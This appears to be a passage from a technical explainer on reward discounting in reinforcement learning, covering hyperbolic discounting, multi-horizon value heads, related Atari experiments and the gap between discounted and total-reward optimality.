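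Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, trace the failure to two properties that only exponential discounting combines. First, discounting a reward from time t back to an earlier time u, and then from u back to now, gives the same result as discounting it directly from t to now. Second, the weight on a reward depends only on the delay, not on the date. A hyperbolic agent loses the first property if it restarts the discount curve at each decision, and the second if it keeps measuring delay from the start of the episode.

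### An unknown risk of ending

Peter Sozou showed in 1998 how hyperbolic weights can arise from uncertainty about risk. If the hazard rate is λ, the chance of surviving to step t is e^(−λt). Suppose the agent doesn't know λ but thinks that low values are more likely than high ones, with probability density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The average hazard rate is then k. To get the overall chance of survival, we average over λ:

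∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

The integral runs from 0 to infinity. Different beliefs about λ give different curves. For example, if λ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to k, the weight is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

The curve flattens because episodes with a high hazard tend to end early, so the ones still running after 100 steps mostly have a low hazard. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) gives the update for a family of beliefs about the hazard rate that includes Sozou's. Under Sozou's belief, the expected hazard rate after t steps is k/(1 + kt). With k = 0.05, it falls from 0.05 per step at the start to about 0.008 after 100 steps.

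This argument supports the hyperbolic curve as seen from the start of the episode, but not restarting the curve later. Suppose you chose to wait for the $1.1 million, and on day 365 the stranger offers you $1 million immediately. After a year without a broken promise, you should estimate the daily hazard rate at about 1/366 and keep waiting. Someone who restarts the curve at k = 1 would take the $1 million.

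### Adding up ordinary Q-values

Fortunately, hyperbolic weights are averages of exponential ones:

∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1 + kt)

Fedus and colleagues use this to build a hyperbolic Q-value from quantities that Q-learning can estimate. Fix a policy π, and let E[rₜ] be the expected reward at step t under that policy. Then

Q^hyp(s, a) = Σ E[rₜ]/(1 + kt)

= Σ E[rₜ] ∫₀¹ (γᵏ)ᵗ dγ

= ∫₀¹ Σ (γᵏ)ᵗ E[rₜ] dγ

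= ∫₀¹ Q^(γᵏ)(s, a) dγ

The third line swaps the sum and the integral, which is allowed when the sums are finite. The last line is an average of ordinary Q-values, all for the policy π, with discounts γᵏ. It can also be written as an integral over the discounts themselves, with weight (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1) on the Q-value at discount γ. The same method works for any discount curve that is a weighted mixture of exponentials, including the one for a uniform hazard.

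A network can't have infinitely many outputs, so Fedus and colleagues use a finite number of *value heads*, output layers that share the rest of the network but have different discounts. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into strips, multiply the width of each strip by the Q-value at its lower edge, and add the results.

Take k = 1, four strips of width 0.25, and a reward of 1 two steps away. The heads have discounts 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so the sum is

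0.25 × (0 + 0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.5625) = 0.219

The true weight is 1/3. Ten equal strips give 0.285, and a hundred give 0.328. The sum is always too low for a delayed positive reward because γᵗ is smallest at the lower edge of each strip.

Equal strips leave few heads with long horizons, so Fedus and colleagues make the strips narrower near 1. The largest discount also has to stay below a ceiling, because learning can become unstable when the discount is near 1. The next table uses their spacing for ten heads with k = 0.05 and a ceiling of 0.999, with the last strip extended to 1. The heads' discounts are 0, 0.945, 0.970 and so on up to 0.9985.

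| Delay in steps | Hyperbolic weight | Sum over ten heads | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.952 | 0.656 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.512 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.167 | 0.136 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.47 |

If the ratio were the same in every row, the error wouldn't affect any choice. The ratio is fairly steady from 1 to 100 steps, but immediate rewards count about 45% too much compared with rewards one step later. This is because the first head has a discount of 0, so it counts only the immediate reward, and it has about a third of the total weight. At very long delays, only the last head still contributes much, and the curve becomes exponential again.

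### Pathworld

Fedus and colleagues tested the method in *Pathworld*, where the agent makes a single choice between paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i, so the number of steps grows faster than the reward. The agent learned hyperbolic values with k = 0.05 in a safe version of the task. In the test version, each episode had a hidden hazard rate drawn from Sozou's distribution with the same k, and rewards counted in full if the agent survived to collect them.

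The true value of path i is therefore i/(1 + 0.05i²). Here it is for some of the paths, with the values that two ordinary discounts give:

| Path | Steps | True value | Value at γ = 0.975 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 1.67 | 1.81 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.22 | 2.67 | 3.41 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.22 | 2.66 | 3.89 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.03 | 2.02 | 4.28 |
| 9 | 81 | 1.78 | 1.16 | 3.99 |
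| 10 | 100 | 1.67 | 0.80 | 3.66 |

The summed heads matched the true values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount. Ten heads spaced as above would undervalue most paths by about a fifth or more, so the result presumably comes from a finer sum. Lowering the ceiling from 0.999 to 0.99 raised the error to 0.233, and a ceiling of 0.95 raised it to 1.638.

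Despite these errors in value, an agent with γ = 0.975 still picks path 4, one of the two best. It would choose a worse path only if some paths were closed. For example, if only paths 2 and 9 were open, it would take path 2, which is worth slightly less. An agent with γ = 0.99 takes path 7, which is worth about 9% less than the best.

Fedus and colleagues also tested agents whose k didn't match the true hazard. With the true k at 0.05, the error was 0.493 for an agent that used k = 0.1, 0.814 for k = 0.025 and 1.281 for k = 0.2. The last two errors are larger than the error from the best single discount, although a designer who didn't know the hazard could easily choose a bad γ too.

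When the true hazard was uniform with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's lead nearly disappeared. Its error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for the exponential agent at γ = 0.975. The hyperbolic curve is still more robust than a badly chosen γ, but here it is only slightly more accurate than a well-chosen one. For path 4, whose true value is 2.00, the hyperbolic estimate of 2.22 is closer than the exponential estimate of 2.67. For path 10, whose true value is 1.00, the exponential estimate of 0.80 is closer than the hyperbolic estimate of 1.67.

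### One policy for all the heads

The identity holds for one fixed policy, and Pathworld meets this condition because the agent has no decisions to make after its first choice. Most tasks involve later choices. Fedus and colleagues describe training the heads with standard Q-learning, in which each head's target uses the maximum of its own estimates at the next state. Each head then estimates the value of continuing with the policy that is best for its own discount.

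The three-state game shows the problem if we add a state Z just before A. In A, the agent can collect 6 points immediately, or dig and receive 10 points two steps later. In Z, it can either take 3.2 points and stop or move to A for no points. Let k = 1.

For discounts below about 0.77, the best continuation in A is to collect, so moving there from Z is worth 6γ. Above 0.77, the best continuation is to dig, so the move is worth 10γ³. The average over all discounts from 0 to 1 is 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4, so the agent moves to A. But the hyperbolic value of moving to A is only 6/2 = 3 if the agent then collects and 10/4 = 2.5 if it then digs, so it should have taken the 3.2 points. The estimate of 3.4 is too high because it combines the value of collecting at some heads with the value of digging at others, and no policy does both.

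Taking a separate maximum for each head can raise the estimate but never lower it, because the average of several maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the average. Using the combined value to choose one next action, and using that action in every head's target, avoids this bias. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) does this. In the example, each head would then learn 6γ, and these values average to the correct 3.

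### Tasks that never end

A reward of one point on every step forever has a finite value under any γ below 1, but under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 its value is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Fedus and colleagues therefore consider only tasks that end.

Under the hazard interpretation, the value of receiving one point per step is the average length of an episode. Sozou's distribution makes hazards close to zero likely enough that this average is infinite. Schultheis and colleagues instead use the weights 1/(1 + t/β)^α, which follow from a more general belief about the hazard. They prove that bounded rewards have a finite optimal value if α is greater than 1. *Non-exponential reward discounting in deep reinforcement learning*, a thesis from Kansas State University, also adds a second parameter to the hyperbolic curve, to control how sensitive the agent is to delay.

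With a finite number of heads, the sum stays finite because the largest discount is below 1, but its value depends on that discount. For k = 1 and a reward of one point on every step, the integral up to a largest discount g is −ln(1 − g), which is 4.6 for g = 0.99, 6.9 for 0.999 and 9.2 for 0.9999. Each extra nine adds 2.3, so the designer's choice of largest discount determines the value of an endless task.

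### Plans the agent abandons

Suppose the three-state game comes at the end of a five-step corridor, again with k = 1. At the entrance, collecting in A is worth 6/6 = 1 and digging is worth 10/8 = 1.25, so the agent plans to dig. When it reaches A, it recomputes the values. Collecting is now worth 6 and digging 10/3, or about 3.3, so it collects, even though it has learned nothing new on the way.

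Economists call this *time inconsistency*. Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that if an agent restarts the same discount curve at every moment, only an exponential curve guarantees that it will follow its plans. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) extended the result to agents whose discount curve changes with age. Such an agent is consistent in every environment exactly when its later weights on the remaining rewards are its original weights multiplied by a constant. If the curve restarts at each step, only exponential weights meet this condition.

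In the worst case, an inconsistent agent gets no reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe a task where the agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 now, 2/3 on the next step, 3/4 on the one after, and so on. An agent that counts only the current step and the next one always prefers to wait one more step, so it waits forever. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05 would stop by the twentieth step at the latest, because by then the discount for waiting outweighs any remaining growth in the reward. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in an exponential discount, cause only small losses.

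Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested whether a simulated planner with exponential discounting keeps to its plan, by comparing each action with the one planned a step earlier. The planner had a correct model of its environment, and could take 4 points at any time or work through six steps for 1,000. With discount factors from 0.1 to 1, it never departed from its plan, although at 0.4 and below it always took the small reward.

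An agent that knows it will change its mind can plan around its later choices. Lattimore and Hutter treat its successive selves as players in a game and look for an equilibrium, in which no self gains by changing its own action while the others keep to theirs. They prove that an equilibrium exists under mild conditions, but there may be several. In the waiting task, the agent takes the 1/2 immediately in one equilibrium and the 2/3 on the next step in another. If training settles on exact values, a network with fixed weights on its heads and one shared next action would also reach such an equilibrium, since each action is the best one given the actions that follow.

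### Counting time from the start

The other way to avoid broken plans is to keep counting from the start of the episode. If d(t) is the original weight at step t, the Bellman equation works again with a discount that changes over time:

Q(s, a, t) = E[ r + (d(t + 1)/d(t)) max Q(s′, a′, t + 1) ]

For hyperbolic weights with k = 1, the one-step discount rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and so on towards 1. The agent in the corridor reaches A at step 5, when digging is worth 10 × 6/8 = 7.5 and collecting is worth 6, so it digs as planned. An agent that starts in A should collect instead. The best action in A depends on the time, so the network needs the time as an input. Schultheis et al. and Moghimi et al. both criticise the 2019 method for leaving it out.

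When a network has several heads, Moghimi and colleagues multiply each head's weight by γᵗ, where γ is that head's discount and t is the number of steps taken, and then rescale the weights to add up to 1. If two heads with discounts of 0.5 and 0.9 start with equal weights, their weights after five steps are 5% and 95%. An agent that has survived five steps should update its beliefs about an unknown hazard in the same way, so this method fits Sozou's argument better than fixed weights do.

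Other recent methods also let the discount vary over time. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a form of Q-learning that found the best policy in a small grid under several discount schedules, where ordinary Q-learning without the time as an input could not. Ko and Huh simulate the future instead of estimating values. They calculate how a small change in the current state would affect the discounted reward, and choose the action accordingly. Their method works whether or not the discount curve restarts, but it needs a differentiable simulator.

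Moghimi and colleagues tested their time-dependent weights on 50 Atari games, with k = 0.05 and three training runs per game. The agent scored higher than a version with fixed weights in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. Part of the advantage came from having the time as an input. When the fixed-weight version also received it, the agent with time-dependent weights scored higher in 33 games and the median improvement fell to 8%.

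The scores are sums of clipped rewards, not hyperbolic returns, so consistency may not explain even this smaller gain. The changing weights also shift control to the heads with the longest horizons as a game goes on, which could raise the scores by itself. An agent that always acted on its largest discount factor did worse than the new agent in 36 games, which counts against this explanation. But that agent didn't receive the time as an input, so the comparison doesn't rule the explanation out.

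## What is gained by estimating value over several horizons at once?

A network with several value heads can do more than combine their values into a hyperbolic one. In the Atari agents that Fedus and colleagues built, the lower layers turn the screen into a list of features, and each head is one more layer that turns those features into a value for every action. All the heads learn from the same stored experience, each with its own discount.

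The agent can take only one action at a time, so the designer also has to decide how to choose it from the heads' value estimates. The agent can use one head and ignore the others, combine the heads' estimates with fixed weights, pick a head for each episode, or change the weights from state to state.

### Reading a delay from two heads

Suppose a single reward lies ahead and the head with γ = 0.99 outputs 0.904. The reward could be 1 point after 10 steps or 2 points after 79 steps, and this head gives no way to tell. A second head at γ = 0.9 separates the two cases:

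| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point after 10 steps | 0.904 | 0.349 | 0.386 |
| 2 points after 79 steps | 0.904 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

If the reward is R and the delay is t, the two values are R × 0.9ᵗ and R × 0.99ᵗ. Dividing them cancels R and leaves (0.9/0.99)ᵗ, so

t = ln(ratio) / ln(0.9/0.99)

Once t is known, R follows from either head.

The estimated delay is only as accurate as the smaller of the two values. In the second row, an error of 0.01 in the γ = 0.9 head changes the estimate from 79 steps to 47. Heads at 0.99 and 0.999 suit that delay much better, and the same error in the 0.99 head would give 78 steps. With several rewards ahead, the ratio of two heads gives only a blend of their delays. In principle, n exact heads determine a stream of rewards over n steps, but the answer becomes extremely sensitive to small errors.

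The heads also have to estimate values for the same policy. Suppose each head instead uses the policy that is best for its own γ. One step before A in the three-state game, the best policy for γ = 0.5 is to collect, which gives a value of 6 × 0.5 = 3, while the best policy for γ = 0.9 is to dig, which gives 10 × 0.729 = 7.29. Applying the formula to these two values would give a reward of 8.5 points after 1.5 steps, which doesn't exist in the game.

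### The Atari experiments

Fedus and colleagues added ten heads to Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network. Their version of Rainbow learns the whole distribution of returns instead of just the average, uses targets that include several real rewards, and replays surprising experiences more often. The hyperbolic agent, which chooses actions using a weighted sum of its heads' outputs, beat Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three training runs per game.

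They then built a second agent, Multi-Rainbow, which learns the same ten heads but acts only on the one with the largest discount, 0.99. It did about as well. The head that chooses Multi-Rainbow's actions estimates an ordinary exponentially discounted return, so the hyperbolic discount can't be the reason for its gains. The difference from Rainbow is that nine other heads also send their errors back through the shared layers during training. Fedus and colleagues therefore describe the extra heads as an *auxiliary task*, a prediction that a network learns because learning it improves the shared features, whether or not the agent uses the prediction.

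The comparison is weaker evidence about hyperbolic discounting in general. With ten heads, k = 0.01 and a largest discount of 0.99, the paper's spacing rule puts every nonzero discount between about 0.97 and 0.99, or horizons of roughly 33 to 100 steps. A weighted sum over such a narrow range is close to a single exponential discount, so the two agents had similar objectives. Atari games also lack the hidden, varying risk of ending that would justify hyperbolic weights.

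Multi-Rainbow scored higher than Rainbow in 39 of 60 games, lower in 18 and the same in 3. It scored 64,985 on Seaquest against Rainbow's 11,792, but only 889 on Private Eye against Rainbow's 21,591. With three runs per game, one lucky or unlucky run can account for much of a gap that large, so the count of games is more informative than any one score.

Fedus and colleagues tested how the extra heads combine with Rainbow's other parts on ten randomly chosen games. They first added the heads to C51, which learns the distribution of returns but lacks Rainbow's other two improvements, and scores rose in nine games. Adding prioritized replay, which picks experiences with large prediction errors more often, then hurt the multi-horizon agent in four of the ten games (Pong, Venture, Gravitar and Zaxxon). Prioritized replay usually helps, but here the priority was the average error over all ten heads,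 only one of which chose the actions. In preliminary runs, using the error of the largest-discount head instead looked better about halfway through training.

These results make better features the most likely explanation, but they don't show that the *variety* of horizons matters. Ten heads with the same discount would be a useful control. If they helped just as much, the benefit would come from training more outputs.

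### Building long horizons from short ones

Multi-Rainbow's heads share features but otherwise learn separately, so a long-horizon head gets no direct help from a short-horizon one. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, proposed a method called TD(Δ) that links them. It learns the value at the shortest horizon and then the *differences* between successive horizons. With two discounts γ₀ < γ₁, the difference is W = V₁ − V₀, and for a fixed policy it obeys its own Bellman equation:

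W(s) = E[ (r + γ₁V₁(s′)) − (r + γ₀V₀(s′)) ]

= E[ (γ₁ − γ₀)V₀(s′) + γ₁W(s′) ]

Subtracting the shorter-horizon value from the longer-horizon one cancels the reward r. In learning the difference, (γ₁ − γ₀)V₀(s′), a fraction of the shorter-horizon value at the next state, replaces r.

This works in the three-state game for a policy that always digs. With discounts of 0.5 and 0.9, state C is worth 10 at both, so W is 0 in C. In B, W is 0.4 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 4, the difference between B's values of 9 and 5. In A, W is 0.4 × 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, the difference between A's values of 8.1 and 2.5.

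Splitting the value by horizon lets each component have its own settings. A short-horizon component can learn from targets that contain only a few real rewards and are therefore less noisy, while the long-horizon ones use more. However, errors in the short components carry over into the long ones. The split also doesn't improve learning by itself. Romoff and colleagues prove that with a linear approximation, equal step sizes and matching settings for how far each target looks ahead, the components add up after every update to exactly what ordinary learning would have produced.

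They tested the method on nine Atari games with PPO, an algorithm that learns a policy directly and uses value estimates to guide it. The horizons went down from 100 steps by halving. They also ran a control, PPO+, whose network has as many value outputs as TD(Δ) but simply adds them up and trains the sum. The scores are averages of ten runs:

| Game | Rewards per 100 steps | PPO | PPO+ | TD(Δ) |
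| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hero | 13.46 | 21,038 | 23,511 | 29,074 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 13.27 | 1,888 | 1,876 | 2,273 |
| Q-bert | 12.26 | 11,735 | 10,594 | 13,428 |
| Zaxxon | 1.15 | 7,366 | 7,006 | 396 |
| Wizard of Wor | 1.07 | 3,408 | 2,870 | 2,118 |

TD(Δ) did well in games with frequent rewards but badly where rewards are rare, and it hardly learned to play Zaxxon. Limiting how far the short-horizon targets look ahead raised the Zaxxon score to 3,291. Using only two components, with a longer shortest horizon, brought TD(Δ) to about PPO's level in both games where it had done badly. When rewards are rare, a horizon of one or two steps contains almost nothing to learn from, and its errors carry over to the longer components. PPO+ did no better than PPO overall, so extra outputs alone don't explain the gains in the first three rows. *Composite Q-learning* (2019) adapts the idea to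 Q-learning from stored experience, where targets with several real rewards are harder to use.

Another way to build up a long horizon is to cut rewards off sharply instead of fading them out. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, train one output for the next step's reward, another for the next two steps, and so on up to a final horizon H. Each output learns from the one before it:

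Qʰ(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Qʰ⁻¹(s′, a′) ], with Q⁰ = 0

Rounds 1, 2 and 3 of the hand calculation for the three-state game are exactly the values for horizons of one, two and three steps, and the preferred action in A changes from collecting to digging at the third. For a fixed policy, subtracting the two-step value from the three-step value leaves the expected reward on the third step, multiplied by γ². This difference shows when rewards arrive, without the delicate ratios required with ordinary heads. The subtraction is no longer exact when each horizon has its own greedy policy.

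The main benefit is stability. With ordinary bootstrapping, an error can feed back into itself, but here no output trains on itself. The one-step output trains only on real rewards, and the two-step output trains on the one-step output. De Asis and colleagues tested this on Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem known for making ordinary value learning diverge. With a horizon of 100 steps, their method was unstable at first and then converged consistently over 1,000 runs. Since each value sums a fixed number of rewards, γ can also be 1 in a task that never ends.

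De Asis and colleagues then compared a fixed-horizon network with 64 horizons to a deep Q-network on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, with 30 runs each and no target networks. The fixed-horizon network improved more steadily and performed about the same with γ = 0.99 as with γ = 1. The deep Q-network diverged at once with γ = 1, and adding a target network helped only slightly. But all 64 outputs of the fixed-horizon network shared their hidden layers, so a change to one could still disturb another, and the theoretical protection against feedback no longer strictly applied. They suggest that learning so many predictions also improved the shared features, as in the Atari experiments.

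A longer fixed horizon wasn't always better. In a maze where a random move replaced the agent's choice 75% of the time, a horizon of 8 steps was too short, but 16 did considerably better than 32 or 48, even though the best policy needed about 62 steps on average to get out.

### Making the discount an input

Separate heads cover only the discounts the designer picked in advance. Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues (2019), in *Gamma-Nets*, instead feed γ into the network along with the state, so one network can estimate the value at any discount in its training range. Every update trains it on eight discounts: the two ends of the range, with horizons of 1 and 100 steps, three drawn evenly by γ, and three drawn evenly by horizon. Drawing only by γ would produce mostly very short horizons. They also multiply the errors by 1 − γ to keep the large long-horizon values from dominating.

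The network, which takes γ as an input, was tested on 269 moments saved from a trained agent's games of Centipede. Each moment was replayed to the end 1,000 times to measure the true discounted returns. The network's advantage over separate networks trained for single horizons is compactness, and it was only slightly less accurate than they were. For horizons in between, a weighted average of the two nearest single-horizon networks' estimates was more accurate than the network's own estimate.

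Some versions also got a low average error by always outputting the mean return, so Sherstan and colleagues checked that the outputs rose and fell with the true returns. Their network never chose an action in these tests, so the results concern only prediction.

### Choosing the discount during training

An agent that can estimate values at several discounts could also learn from experience which one to use, as Agent57 does. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) report in *Agent57* that it was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games.

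Agent57 learns 32 policies with one set of shared weights. Each policy has its own discount, from 0.99 to 0.9999, and its own size of bonus reward for seeing new things. The policies with the largest bonuses have the shortest horizons, because novelty rewards arrive frequently. The policies trained mostly on the game score have the longest horizons, up to 10,000 steps.

At the start of each episode, a simple trial-and-error rule called a bandit picks one of the 32 policies, keeps it until the episode ends, and then records the undiscounted game score. During training, it compares the policies over the last 160 episodes and picks at random half the time, so its preference can change as the agent improves. During evaluation, it uses a longer record and picks at random only 1% of the time. The network's values are still discounted, but the bandit uses total reward to choose the discount.

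Long horizons matter in games like Skiing, where the only reward comes at the end and depends on gates the player may have missed much earlier. But Agent57's success doesn't isolate the effect of adaptive discounts, because the bandit picks discount and exploration together, and the agent also has separate networks for game rewards and novelty rewards and a longer memory during training. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues credit the longer memory with the improvement on Solaris, another game with long delays.

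The bandit needs whole episodes to compare discounts. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, adjust γ continuously. Their agent updates its weights θ on one batch of experience using the current γ, which gives new weights θ′. It then measures how good θ′ is on a second batch, using a fixed reference discount. If J is that measure, the chain rule gives the effect of a small change in γ:

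dJ/dγ = (dJ/dθ′) × (dθ′/dγ)

The agent then moves γ in the direction that would have improved the update. Changing γ changes what the values mean, so the network also takes γ as an input to keep its estimates from going out of date with every adjustment.

Judging every γ by the same reference discount keeps γ from collapsing to its lowest allowed value, as it did in *AdaGamma*, but the designer has to choose that reference. An agent trained this way, which learns a policy directly, set a record at the time on the 57 Atari games.

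*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also lets γ differ between states in a small example with ten steps. Half the steps give a reliable reward of 0.1, and the others give noise that averages zero. With a reference discount of 1, the method learned a high γ on the reliable steps and a low one on the noisy steps. The low values kept noise out of the estimates and did not reflect how much later rewards were worth. In preliminary Atari tests, a γ for each state gave no significant benefit, so the full experiments used one γ for all states. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) uses the same technique to learn the entire training target with a second neural network.

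### Mixing heads state by state

Two methods from 2026 keep each head's discount fixed and vary the heads' weights from state to state. *Q(γ_H)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, 2026) bases the weights on how clearly one action stands out. Its main version has five heads, with discounts of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99, each trained by ordinary Q-learning.

In each state, the agent takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest head values for each action and converts these midpoints into probabilities. If the probabilities are nearly equal, its confidence is close to 0, and the shortest-horizon head gets 54% of the weight and the longest 3%. If one action has nearly all the probability, its confidence is close to 1, and the shortest-horizon head gets 3% and the longest 54%. This is meant to make the agent rely on short horizons while its estimates are still vague and on longer ones later.

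They first tested this on eight small problems without neural networks, with ten runs each. On two problems with delayed rewards, the new method averaged fewer steps per episode over training than any of four standard single-discount methods. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, it averaged 203.6 steps, compared with 216.5 for the best single-discount method. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, it averaged 192.8, compared with 197.0. On each of the other six problems, at least one single-discount method did better. Albelaihi and Altahhan gave the single-discount methods an advantage by picking the best discount for each after seeing the results.

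In Mountain Car they also gave the same five heads equal weights everywhere, and the average was again 216.5, no better than with the best single discount. The improvement therefore came from changing the weights. In the Atari agents, by contrast, the extra heads helped without any mixing. The small problems used fixed features, so extra heads had no shared layers to improve.

A neural network version with three heads beat double DQN by 7.0% on Mountain Car, 8.5% on Acrobot and 6.3% on pole balancing. Only the Mountain Car result was statistically significant. On that task, the three-headed network scored about −184 points per episode, compared with −198 for double DQN and −200 for an agent that never gets up the hill.

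The method is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards, as Albelaihi and Altahhan acknowledge. With their settings, if two actions have midpoints of 1.0 and 1.1, the agent's confidence is 0.03 and the longest-horizon head gets about 3% of the weight. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the task or the best policy at any single discount, but it raises the midpoints to 10 and 11, the confidence to 0.87, and that head's weight to 35%. Albelaihi and Altahhan suggest adjusting the scale automatically in future versions.

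Samiei and colleagues learn the weights instead. Their heads have discounts from 0.5 to 1 and store values in tables. A small gating network computes the weights from the current state. It is trained to reduce the combined value's error in the Bellman equation with γ = 1, so that the mixture predicts the undiscounted total reward as well as possible.

They tested this agent on three grid tasks in a row, for 4,000 episodes each, over ten runs. It had to gather 40 scattered rewards in the first task, reach a goal worth 40 points while avoiding lava in the second, and in the third reach a jackpot worth 36 points before it disappeared and collect eight small rewards worth 4 points in all. The best single horizons were 16 to 32 steps for the first task, 32 to 512 for the second and 128 for the third. The agent scored between 36 and 40 on every task, about as well as the best single discount. It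 always won the jackpot but often missed some of the small rewards. At each switch, the experimenters reset its exploration and set a learning rate chosen for the new task, so the agent didn't have to detect the changes itself.

The weights were less reliable. In the third task, five of the ten runs put more weight on discounts that did poorly when used alone. A head with γ = 1 that had learned its values perfectly would satisfy the undiscounted equation exactly, so giving it all the weight would be optimal under the gate's training rule. But γ = 1 was not among the best discounts for any of the three tasks. When the gate selects a useful shorter horizon, it must be because the values at γ = 1 are still inaccurate, so the choice reflects how well each head has learned as well as which horizon suits the task.

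### What is the agent's horizon when the weights change?

Multi-Rainbow acts on a head with a 100-step horizon, whatever its other heads estimate, and Agent57 uses one horizon per episode. The horizon of a mixture is harder to describe, even when its weights are fixed. If two heads with discounts of 0.70 and 0.99 are weighted equally, their average discount is 0.845, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 6.5 steps, but the average of their horizons is 52 steps. The second figure matches the earlier definition because it is the sum of the mixture's weights on future rewards. The mixture gives a reward 40 steps away a weight of 0.33, while a single discount of 0.845 would give it 0.001.

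A head's weight in the mixture can also differ greatly from its influence on the choice of action. If the only reward is 40 steps away, the γ = 0.70 head gives every action a value close to zero, so it barely affects the choice. The γ = 0.99 head can then determine the action with only 3% of the weight. Albelaihi and Altahhan report the average discount in each state, which ranged from 0.77 to 0.95 in Mountain Car, but only as a summary of the weights. They point out that it isn't the discount of any equivalent Bellman equation.

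When the weights change between states, the agent can also abandon its plans. Suppose that one step before A in the three-state game, the agent can stop with 6.5 points or move on to A for no reward. An agent with γ = 0.9 moves on, digs and ends up with 10. An agent with γ = 0.5 stops with 6.5. If the weights favour γ = 0.9 before A and γ = 0.5 in A, the agent moves on because digging later is worth 7.29, but in A it collects the loose bricks and ends up with 6, which is less than it would have got with either discount throughout.

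The problem, as in the hyperbolic agent, is that each head values its own best policy. In Samiei and colleagues' method, every head instead estimates the value of what the mixture will do. The γ = 0.9 head would then learn that moving on is worth only 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and the agent would stop with 6.5. It would still miss the 10 points, because the weights in A favour the short horizon.

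## When does the best discounted policy miss the highest total reward?

Suppose a network has learned Q∗ exactly for its training discount, and the agent always takes the action with the highest value. The agent can still get less than the highest possible total reward, as the agent with γ = 0.5 did in the three-state game.

Van Seijen and colleagues call this loss the *metric gap*. It is the difference, on the designer's performance metric, between the score of the best possible policy and the score of the policy that maximizes the discounted return. In the three-state game, the metric gap is 4 points at γ = 0.5 and zero at γ = 0.9.

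### Three tasks with a twelve-step limit

Van Seijen and colleagues designed small tasks to study how the metric gap depends on γ. In these tasks, an agent moves around collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones, and its score is the undiscounted total of its rewards in the first 12 steps. They worked out the best discounted policy at each γ and compared its score with the highest possible score.

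In task A, the agent has to accept a small loss to reach a large reward later. High discount factors give a smaller gap than low ones, as in the three-state game.

In task B, low discount factors do better. The task has a small reward and a large one, and the agent has time to collect both only if it takes the small one first. A simplified version on a line shows why a high discount factor leads the agent to collect them in the wrong order. An object worth 1 point is three steps to the agent's left, and an object worth 2 points is five steps to its right.

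| | First object | Second object | Total in 12 steps | Total with no limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small object first | 1 point on step 3 | 2 points on step 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Large object first | 2 points on step 5 | 1 point on step 13 | 2 | 3 |

When γ is above about 0.76, the agent goes for the large object first, then runs out of time and loses a point. At γ = 0.99, for example, the discounted return is 2.81 for that order and 2.79 for the other. When γ is below 0.76, the agent goes for the small object first because it is nearer, and happens to finish in time. Raising γ towards 1 doesn't help, because the discounted return doesn't include the deadline. The same problem can occur without a strict time limit. In task B, the pattern was similar when the score was the number of steps needed to collect everything. In the version on a line, that number would be 11 or 13, depending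 on the order.

Task C adds wind, which pushes the agent to the left 40% of the time whatever it does. The agent can pass close to a bad object and risk being blown into it, or take a longer detour. An intermediate γ works best, but no γ produces a policy that reaches the highest total reward. The best policy for the 12-step score depends on the time as well as the position. A detour that makes sense on step 2 may be pointless on step 9, but the discounted policy takes the same action from a given position on both steps.

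Because the time limit is part of the task here, the gaps in tasks B and C would close if training treated the twelfth step as a true ending, gave the network the remaining time as an input, and used γ = 1. But the network would then have to learn what to do at each time step separately, which is the main reason van Seijen and colleagues give for preferring an objective without a deadline.

### Blackwell optimality

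In a large class of tasks without a hidden deadline, the best discounted policy also earns the highest total reward if γ is high enough. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every task with finitely many states and actions, and fixed rewards and transition probabilities, has a policy that is optimal at every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is called *Blackwell optimal*. If every episode ends within some fixed number of steps, a Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest total reward, because each policy's discounted return approaches its total reward as γ approaches 1.

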